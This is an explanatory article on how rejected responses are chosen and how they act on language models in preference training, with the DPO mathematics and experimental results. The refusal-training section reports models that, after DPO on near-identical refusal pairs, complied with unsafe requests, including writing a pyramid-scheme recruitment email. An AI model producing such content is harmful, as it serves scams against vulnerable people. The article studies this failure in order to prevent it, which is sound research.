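# Choosing rejected responses for preference training of language models

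## What is a rejected response, and how is it used in training?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, and answers by drawing from those probabilities. Developers shape the probabilities first by pre-training the model on a large body of text, then by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates good example answers. Many then add preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons called preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response, and a rejected response (also called a negative) that some judge liked less. Training moves the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one.

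Generating responses takes little compute, so a developer usually has many candidates for each prompt, and several of them could serve as the rejected response. Researchers disagree about how to choose one and how much the choice matters.

### Why imitation is not enough

SFT minimizes $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the example answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives that answer. The formula includes no bad answers. Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe this as a limitation because the model learns "only from positive examples", which makes it hard to learn what not to write. Raising the probability of a good answer lowers the total probability of all other answers, but bad answers that resemble it can still become more likely. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee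 and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small model, on only the chosen responses from a set of human comparisons. As the model learned to write dialogue in general, the log-probability of the rejected responses also rose, sometimes above that of the chosen ones.

A pair can also teach a model something that neither response shows alone. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a toy goal, the number of bold section headings in an answer. The starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote 5.9 on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Preference training on three-heading answers over two-heading answers raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Swapping the labels lowered it to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal counts left it close to 5.9. The model learned from each pair whether to write more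 or fewer headings, but not how many to write.

The effect is much smaller on ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 on benchmarks before Geng and colleagues trained it on responses from weaker models. SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average to 56.1, while preference training on the pairs of chosen and rejected responses raised it to 64.5. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the same pattern at larger scale. Further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the developers' open model worse, but the same texts became useful when paired with much poorer ones.

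Preference training in the broad sense does not require pairs. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which uses single responses marked good or bad but still needs the bad ones.

### From a comparison to a loss

To learn from comparisons, a trainer needs a model of how judges make them. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$, a number for how good it is, and that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

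$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred 50% of the time. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response is preferred 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, as Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) point out in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* The mathematical reason for including a second response is that, within this model, a response with nothing to compare it to gives no information about its reward. The model is also an idealization. Raheja and Pochhi list two ways people's preferences violate it. They can be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A, and they differ between annotators.

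A reward model is a network that scores responses as judges would. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, developers train it by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the network's parameters $\phi$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, they then train the language model to earn high scores without straying far from where it started:

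$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the model being trained, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model, normally taken after SFT. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts and the policy's responses. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over those responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards responses unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

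Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution of the problem above for any reward $r$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

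$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which nobody can afford. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so it cancels. With the policy in place of $\pi^*$, what remains is the implicit reward of a response:

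$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

This is $\beta$ times the log of how much more probable the response is under the policy than under the reference. Fitting the policy to the observed preferences by maximum likelihood then yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

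where the average now runs over the preference pairs. The chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's is the implicit-reward margin.

To illustrate the loss with made-up numbers, suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, partway through training, we have one chosen response and two candidates for the rejected response.

| Response | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Implicit reward |
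|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −120 | −115 | 0.5 |
| Rejected, candidate A | −110 | −118 | −0.8 |
| Rejected, candidate B | −95 | −93 | 0.2 |

With candidate A, the margin is 0.5 − (−0.8) = 1.3, the predicted chance that a judge prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(1.3) = 0.79$, and the loss is $-\log 0.79 = 0.24$. With candidate B, the margin is only 0.3 and the loss is 0.55. At the start of training, when the policy and reference are the same, every pair has a loss of $\log 2 = 0.69$. Candidate B is far more probable under the policy than the chosen response (log-probabilities of −93 and −115), but the margin is still positive because the loss compares changes from the reference rather than the probabilities themselves. The margin also controls how strongly a pair changes the model, through the gradient of the loss.

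DPO is no longer new, but developers still use it. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) give three reasons in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*: it needs less compute than methods that generate fresh responses during training, it works where no program can check the answer, and it leaves a better starting point for later reinforcement learning than SFT alone. Their version of DPO divides each log ratio by the response's length in tokens, to reduce the influence of long responses.

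### Where rejected responses come from

Choosing a rejected response requires a text and a reason to believe that it is worse than the preferred response. *DCRM* (2025) similarly sorts preference datasets by the source of the responses and the rule used to decide which one is preferred.

Rejected responses originally came from human comparisons. In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the SFT model writes two responses and a person picks the better one. People can also write the better response themselves. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports a dataset of 5,386 pairs for 2,243 prompts, with about 2.3 rejected responses per prompt. An expert wrote the accepted response in 91% of the pairs.

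More often, a machine judges responses sampled from the model being trained. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) samples four responses per prompt from its SFT model, uses a larger model to score each one (for most data, from 1 to 10 for helpfulness), and takes the highest-scored as chosen and the lowest-scored as rejected. It discards pairs in which one response is more than one and a half times as long as the other. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) also takes rejected responses only from the team's own models, and it requires the judge's scores for the two responses to differ by at least 2 points. Other datasets pool responses from several models. UltraFeedback, which many of the experiments in this field use, has four responses per prompt. *SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes the common practice of pairing the best-scored response with one of the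 other three, picked at random, as the rejected response.

A weaker model can supply rejected responses without a judge. Geng and colleagues took chosen responses from a model with 3 billion parameters and rejected ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family, assuming that the larger model's responses were better. The model they trained on these pairs matched the benchmark performance of Tülu 3, an open model whose preference data had cost about 10,000 US dollars in judging fees alone. The Olmo 3 developers used a larger difference in size, taking chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion.

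Curci and colleagues object that a fixed pair of models differs in style as well as quality. If the larger model uses some stylistic feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller in a share $p_r$, then a guess at the label based only on that feature is correct with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}|p_c - p_r|$. If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, this probability is 75%, and collecting more data from the same two models does not reduce it. In their test on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, response pairs drawn from many models and ranked by a judge raised the average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points, whereas data from a single pair of models left it unchanged on average (−0.1). Geng's group trained different models on different prompts, so the two findings do not directly contradict each other, but a single weak model now seems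 a riskier source than the first result suggested. The Olmo 3 developers also got further gains on their non-reasoning model by adding judge-ranked pairs.

Another way to get a rejected response is to corrupt a good answer on purpose. Rao and colleagues, who trained with KTO rather than DPO, had the model rewrite correct answers to contain a factual error, a logical flaw or a fabrication. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 70.2 over seven benchmarks with these negatives, compared with 65.7 with ordinary UltraFeedback negatives. Llama3-8B gained almost entirely in truthfulness, and its reasoning and mathematics scores fell. *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025), which describes a family of small clinical models, used GPT-4o to generate "marginally wrong" outputs, each with an error type drawn at random from a list of twelve that included ambiguity, wordiness and misspelling.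 *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) uses a weaker model's wrong answer as the rejected response where a suitable one exists, and otherwise falls back on a minimally altered copy of the correct answer.

When answers are either right or wrong, a checker can sort responses into chosen and rejected. *Q-Reflector* (2026) describes a model that judges an action in a graphical interface from screenshots taken before and after it. The developers sampled five responses per case and compared each verdict with an audited label. For each case, they kept up to the first two responses with wrong verdicts as rejected responses, without ranking them by difficulty. The 880 training cases yielded 559 pairs. Because the check covers only the verdict, a chosen response may still give a bad explanation for the right verdict.

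The source of the rejected responses limits what the preference pairs can teach. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a trade-off for reward models. If every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach format and crude refusals but not subtle truthfulness. If the two responses in a pair are too alike, the labels become noisy and expensive.

### Two selection problems

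The literature uses the word "selection" for two different tasks. In the first, a judge has already scored or compared the candidates, and the trainer decides which of the losers to train on. The LLM-jp-4 developers did this when they took the response with the lowest of four scores. This task also includes discarding whole pairs. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) drops a pair when a reward model scores the policy's own newly generated response above the chosen one. A good choice saves training computation or produces a better model.

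In the other task, the responses have not been judged yet. The trainer has a pool of responses and a limited budget for judgements, and must choose which two responses to show the judge. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 possible pairs. Han and colleagues study this case because human labels usually cost much more than extra responses. No response has been rejected when the trainer chooses the pair, so a rule such as "take the worst" needs a cheaper estimate of quality in place of the judge's. Simply looking for the best response does not help either. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which tests methods for spending a labelling budget, concludes that finding the single best response is a different task from finding the most informative pair.

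The two tasks are easy to confuse because "offline selection" can mean either one. Kveton and colleagues study both, and call selection from already labelled pairs "offline" and selection before labelling "online". Han and colleagues select before labelling, but call their problem "offline" because they fix the whole list of comparisons before the judging begins.

Methods for both tasks fall into three families: random, heuristic, and design-based selection. Heuristic selection follows a rule of thumb about reward or difficulty, such as taking the lowest score or the smallest gap. Design-based selection uses optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, to pick the comparisons expected to add the most information. It often does this by maximizing the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the observations determine the model's parameters.

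### What AlpacaEval 2 measures

Many experiments on these methods report results on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of how well a model follows everyday instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer the same 805 instructions. Another copy of GPT-4 Turbo compares each pair of answers and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and the baseline's own win rate is 50% by definition.

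The judge favors long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, found that telling the baseline model to be concise or detailed moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the identity of the models, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the same requests for concise or detailed answers moved the win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected win rate is still somewhat sensitive to length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024),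 changing only the length requested in the prompt moved one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%, a larger gap than many of the differences between selection methods.

The score also reflects a judge's preferences more than general ability. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct went from 42.2% after SFT to 69.7% after DPO, then fell to 59.8% after the final stage of reinforcement learning, while its score on the MATH benchmark rose from 74.4 to 86.6 to 93.4. With only 805 instructions, the plain win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points near 50%, so a lead of a point or two in a single run is weak evidence that one way of choosing negatives beats another.

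## What does a rejected response do to the model?

Gradient descent trains the policy by adjusting its parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Calculating that direction for a single preference pair shows what the rejected response contributes to the update.

### Two pushes with one weight

Write $m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$ for the implicit-reward margin, so that the pair's DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. The derivative of this loss with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference policy is frozen, so its log-probabilities are constants and vanish from the gradient of the margin:

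$$\nabla_\theta\, m = \beta\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the product of the two:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

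A training step moves against this gradient, pushing the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The same factor, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, scales both pushes.

At a margin of 0, where every pair starts, $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.50. At a margin of 4 it is about 0.02, so the pair has less than a twentieth of its starting weight. At a margin of −2, where the policy has moved the wrong way, it is 0.88. In the worked example of the previous section, candidate A had a margin of 1.3 and candidate B a margin of 0.3. Their factors are 0.21 and 0.43, so B has about twice the weight of A.

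The policy quickly learns to lower the probability of an easy negative. The margin soon grows large and the policy stops learning from the pair, which is the basic argument for using hard negatives. However, the factor measures only how far training has already moved the policy on that pair, not how bad the rejected response is. A false negative can keep a high weight, as a useful hard negative does, because the rest of the data pushes the policy in the opposite direction and keeps the margin small. The factor also differs from the information weight $p(1-p)$ of optimal experimental design, which peaks at a margin of 0 and falls off on both sides.

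### Why the loss can fall while the chosen response loses ground

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. In the worked example, the policy gave the chosen response a log-probability of −115 and candidate A one of −118. If both dropped by 20, to −135 and −138, the margin would still be 1.3 and the loss still 0.24, but the policy would be about 500 million times less likely to write the chosen response. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this property likelihood underdetermination. They point out that after pre-training and SFT both responses are far more probable than meaningless text, so their probabilities tend to fall as training disturbs the model. Once the margin is large, the factor $\sigma(-m)$ is close to zero and the loss does almost nothing to raise them again.

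Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue further that the rejected response dominates the loss. Driving the rejected response's probability to zero sends the margin to infinity and the loss to zero, whatever nonzero probability the chosen response has. Raising the chosen response's probability can increase the margin only by a limited amount, because a probability cannot exceed 1. In their illustration, the reference policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising that probability to 1 would add only $0.1 \times \log 2.5 \approx 0.09$ to the margin.

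They also differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities themselves. For the rejected response, the derivative has size $\beta\sigma(-m)/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, which grows without limit as the probability shrinks. At the starting point of their illustration, it is four times as large as the derivative for the chosen response.

Neither point carries over fully to real training. A long response starts with such a low probability that it is far from the ceiling. At a log-probability of −120, for example, the chosen response could still add 12 to the margin. Training also updates parameters rather than adjusting probabilities directly. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ cancels in the parameter update, which leaves the two equally weighted pushes derived above. Cho and colleagues show that DPO permits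 a solution in which the chosen response never gains probability, but this does not explain why training would move toward that solution.

In a test on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected response. The rejected response's log-probability fell faster. The total probability of the two responses also fell, so other responses must have become more likely.

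Their remedy, bounded DPO, replaces the policy's probability of the rejected response in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1.$$

The mixture's probability for the rejected response never drops below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$. Once the model gives that response almost no probability, the loss can fall further only if the chosen response's probability rises. For a single pair, Cho and colleagues prove that the chosen response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its original probability, or half when $\lambda = 0.5$, as long as the loss falls at every step. The guarantee does not extend to a dataset of many pairs, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

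Differentiating the mixture shows how strong the remedy is. In bounded DPO the push down equals the push up multiplied by

$$\frac{\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, this ratio starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.09 when the rejected response is a tenth as probable as it was at the start, and it would be 0.0003 for candidate A, whose log-probability had dropped by 8. Over whole responses, bounded DPO therefore soon comes close to training on the chosen response alone, with a weight that shrinks as the margin grows.

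Cho and colleagues compared it with two older fixes. The first adds an SFT term on the chosen response to the DPO loss. At common settings ($\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 1 on the SFT term), this term pushes up the chosen response's probability at least ten times as strongly as the DPO term does, and in their small test it moved the policy far from the reference. The second, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty when the chosen response's probability falls below its original value. They tested on IFEval, where a program can check whether responses follow each of 541 instructions, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

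| Method | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded DPO came first in every column of the table, and on the small model it beat ordinary DPO at every value of $\lambda$ tested. But each configuration was run only once, and a score on 541 instructions has a standard error of nearly 2 points, about the size of the lead over DPO, so the consistency of the results is better evidence than any single gap.

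### Where the lost probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* for the fall in the chosen response's probability. Probabilities add up to one, so when both responses in a pair become less likely, other responses become more likely. The displacement is benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, for instance rewordings of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

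To see the effect in its simplest form, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, with one-token answers about whether the model agrees with a statement. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it shifted to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

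Two details make these results less alarming. The falls are measured from the highest value reached during training, not from the start. In Gemma-2B, trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.77 but ended the run 0.71 above its starting value. The swing to the opposite answer could also be brief. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.40 after 5 steps, but by step 25 the largest gains were for "no" and "No" with a space in front.

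Still, the effect occurred with just one prompt and one token, so it doesn't require long responses or conflicting examples. Razin and colleagues trace it to how a language model computes probabilities. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $W_z$, called its unembedding. The token's score is the inner product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$, and the model converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum.

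If training could set each token's score separately, DPO would raise the chosen token's score, lower the rejected token's by the same amount and leave the rest alone. The chosen token would always gain. But training also moves $h$, which all the scores share. The pair pushes $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, and so changes the score of every token $z$ in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle.$$

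A made-up example with two-dimensional vectors shows what can go wrong. The second coordinate measures how affirmative a word is, with "No" at $(1,-1)$ and "Never" at $(1,-2)$. Preferring "No" over "Never" pushes $h$ in the direction $(1,-1) - (1,-2) = (0,1)$, towards affirmation. The table shows one step of size 1, ignoring the change in the unembeddings.

| Token | Unembedding | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
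|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Never (rejected) | (1, −2) | −2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Yes | (1, 1) | +1 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

The step lowers the loss, since "No" goes from 8 times as probable as "Never" to about 22 times. Subtracting one word's vector from the other cancels most of what they have in common, and the remaining direction happens to point toward "Yes". In real models, training also changes the unembeddings in a way that raises the chosen token's probability, so displacement occurs only when the movement of $h$ outweighs this effect. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token's log-probability tends to fall more when the inner product $\langle W_{y_w}, W_{y_l}\rangle$ is larger. They also found that, in all three of their models, the difference between the two unembeddings had a larger component at right angles to the chosen token's vector than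 along it. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, it was about twenty times as large (3.14 against 0.16).

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland had earlier proposed a "squeezing effect" as the explanation, in which pushing down an unlikely response moves probability mainly to the response that is already most likely. Razin and colleagues reply that in the setting Ren and Sutherland analyzed, where $h$ stays fixed, pushing up the chosen response cancels this effect, and the chosen response never loses probability. Squeezing may still influence where the probability goes, but it cannot fully explain why the chosen response loses it.

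### Measuring similarity inside the model

Displacement can happen in another way when responses have many tokens, because each position has its own hidden embedding but all positions share the same unembeddings. When training lowers the probability of a token in the rejected response, it changes that token's unembedding, which also changes the token's score wherever the hidden embedding is similar. If the chosen response uses the same tokens in similar contexts, its probability falls too.

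To turn this into a number for a whole pair, Razin and colleagues add up each response's hidden embeddings. Let $S_w$ be the sum for the chosen response and $S_l$ the sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \lVert S_w\rVert^2.$$

A higher score means more similar responses and, according to the theory, more displacement. In the exact expression, each pair of positions has its own coefficient, between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's predictions at those positions. Razin and colleagues found that most coefficients are positive and set every coefficient to 1. Computing the score then takes a single pass of the model over the data, with no training.

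They tested the prediction on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, with OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. From each dataset they took five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest CHES scores to the highest, and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Training on groups with high scores greatly reduced the log-probability of the chosen responses, while training on groups with the lowest scores increased it. Displacement was not predicted by two simpler measures, the edit distance between the responses (the number of changes needed to turn one into the other) and the similarity of their last hidden embeddings.

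Length may explain part of this success. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings are positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms and raises the score. The rejected response did tend to be the longer one in high-scoring pairs. For filtering, Razin and colleagues therefore use a version of the score that divides $\langle S_w, S_l\rangle$ by the product of the two lengths and $\lVert S_w\rVert^2$ by the square of the chosen response's length.

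### Training a model to refuse, and getting the opposite

Displacement seldom seems to do harm with ordinary instruction-following data, since DPO has improved many models in spite of it. Mathematics and safety training are exceptions. In mathematics, displacement does harm because almost every response other than the chosen one is wrong.

Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refuse most unsafe requests, and trained each to refuse more. They sampled two responses from the model for every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and used a judge model to label each response as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. This is a normal way to build preference pairs from on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model being trained. Because the models were already cautious,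 both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's chosen and rejected responses were both polite refusals that differed by a few words, and after training it wrote the email. As with "No" and "Never", the model could learn little from the pair except to move away from what the two responses shared. Breaking ties at random instead of using the reward model gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of refusals did not cause the drop.

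Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores reversed the outcome, and refusal rates rose. They rose more than when Razin and colleagues kept all the pairs and added an SFT term to the loss. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked too, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. A fourth run used the benchmark's "gold" responses, which came from many different models and had human labels. The change in the chosen responses' mean log-probability complicates the story:

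| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO, lowest-scoring 5% of pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO with SFT term, all pairs | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO, gold responses | +54.6 | +24.9 |

Filtering reduced displacement but did not stop it. The chosen refusals still lost a lot of probability, presumably to other refusals this time. Adding the SFT term stopped displacement but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. A drop in the chosen response's log-probability is therefore a poor sign of trouble by itself, because the effect depends on which responses gain probability.

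The experiment also does not show how much the score itself contributes. The comparison did not include a random 5% of the pairs, so using less data may account for some of the benefit. The low-scoring pairs mostly contained one refusal and one harmful answer, and the judge's labels would have been enough to identify them without embeddings. The score would be more useful where no such labels exist. Razin and colleagues suggest using it to pick sufficiently distinct responses from a pool of candidates, but they tested it only for discarding existing pairs.

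Guo and colleagues change the loss instead of the data. They show that DPO, averaged over all possible responses, has the same gradient as the sum of two terms. The first raises or lowers each response's probability according to how often it beats a random competitor. The second is a regularizer that keeps the policy near the reference by comparing pairs of responses, and it needs no preference labels. In practice, DPO computes the regularizer only on the labelled pairs, so it doesn't change when the probabilities of both responses in a pair fall together. Their method treats all unlabelled responses as one extra response, whose probability is whatever the labelled ones leave over, and includes it in the comparisons. When a labelled pair loses probability to unlabelled responses, the extra response gains it, and the regularizer penalizes the shift.

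### The push down over a whole training run

All these analyses cover either the combined effect of the two pushes or a single step. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tracked each push separately throughout training. They split the DPO gradient into chosen and rejected halves, both weighted by $\beta\sigma(-m)$, and asked whether each half moves the model towards where it ends up.

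Their method, endpoint probing, begins with the fully trained model. Wang and colleagues have it answer prompts that it did not see in training, and call these answers the endpoints. They then go back to each saved checkpoint $\theta_t$ and compute

$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{end}}(\theta_t)^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{end}}$ is the average negative log-probability of the endpoints and $\mathcal{L}$ is the chosen half or the rejected half of the loss. A small training step on $\mathcal{L}$ with learning rate $\eta$ lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{end}}$ by about $\eta\delta$. A positive $\delta$ thus means that this half, acting alone, would make the final answers more probable. Gradients add, so the scores of the two halves sum to the score of the full loss. The approximation is good: across checkpoints, $\delta$ and the actual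 effect of one step had a squared correlation close to 1.

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback. On new prompts from the same dataset, the chosen half moved the model towards its final answers, while the rejected half showed no clear pull in that direction. On prompts from a separate dataset of helpfulness questions, the chosen half moved the model towards its final answers early in training and the rejected half moved it away, but later the roles reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar transition. On unfamiliar prompts, what DPO teaches late in training seems to come mainly from the rejected responses.

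A push with a negative $\delta$ isn't necessarily harmful, because the endpoints are the answers the model happened to reach rather than the best ones. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing each half while its score was negative. They dropped the rejected half early in training in one run and the chosen half late in training in another. Both removals lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval. They interpret this to mean that each half restrains the model while the other directs how it changes. They measured win rates against the SFT model without correcting for length, so differences in answer length could explain part of the drop.

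They built a training method, controlled DPO, on this finding. It multiplies the chosen half by $2(1-\lambda_t)$ and the rejected half by $2\lambda_t$. During training, $\lambda_t$ rises linearly, which shifts emphasis from the chosen responses to the rejected ones. Controlled DPO had a higher average win rate than ordinary DPO on Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3-8B, over three runs each. This result seems at odds with the removal experiments, because controlled DPO also trains on one half alone when $\lambda_t$ is 0 or 1. The gradual change and the doubled weight on the remaining half may make up for the missing half.

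Bounded DPO almost stops lowering the probability of a rejected response once that response has become improbable, while controlled DPO pushes it down harder late in training. Each method beat ordinary DPO in its own tests, but the tests measured different things. Cho and colleagues scored bounded DPO on checkable instructions and mathematics, while Wang and colleagues scored controlled DPO on a judge's preferences. A late push against rejected responses may therefore make answers to unfamiliar prompts read better to a judge without making them more accurate.

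## Is the lowest-scoring response a better negative than a random one?

The simplest way to build a preference pair from scored responses is to choose the highest-scoring one and reject a random one from the rest. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how the developers of Zephyr, a 2023 chat model, built their pairs from UltraFeedback this way. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still uses the resulting set of about 61,000 training pairs. The main alternative is to reject the lowest-scoring response.

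### The case for random negatives

Once the best response is found, choosing the rejected one at random requires no further judging. It also limits the damage from a reward model's errors, which can still affect the chosen response but don't determine which response is rejected. When the candidates are on-policy, random draws reflect how often the model produces each kind of response. The lowest-scoring of 200 responses is something the model writes perhaps once in 200 attempts, so making it rarer may change little of what users see.

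*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares training on random pairs of on-policy responses, labelled by a judge during training, with an active method that searches for informative pairs. The active method gave no consistent gain in win rate over the starting model and took about 20 times as long per round of labelling and training. The paper suggests that a capable model's own responses are varied and relevant enough for random pairs to train it well.

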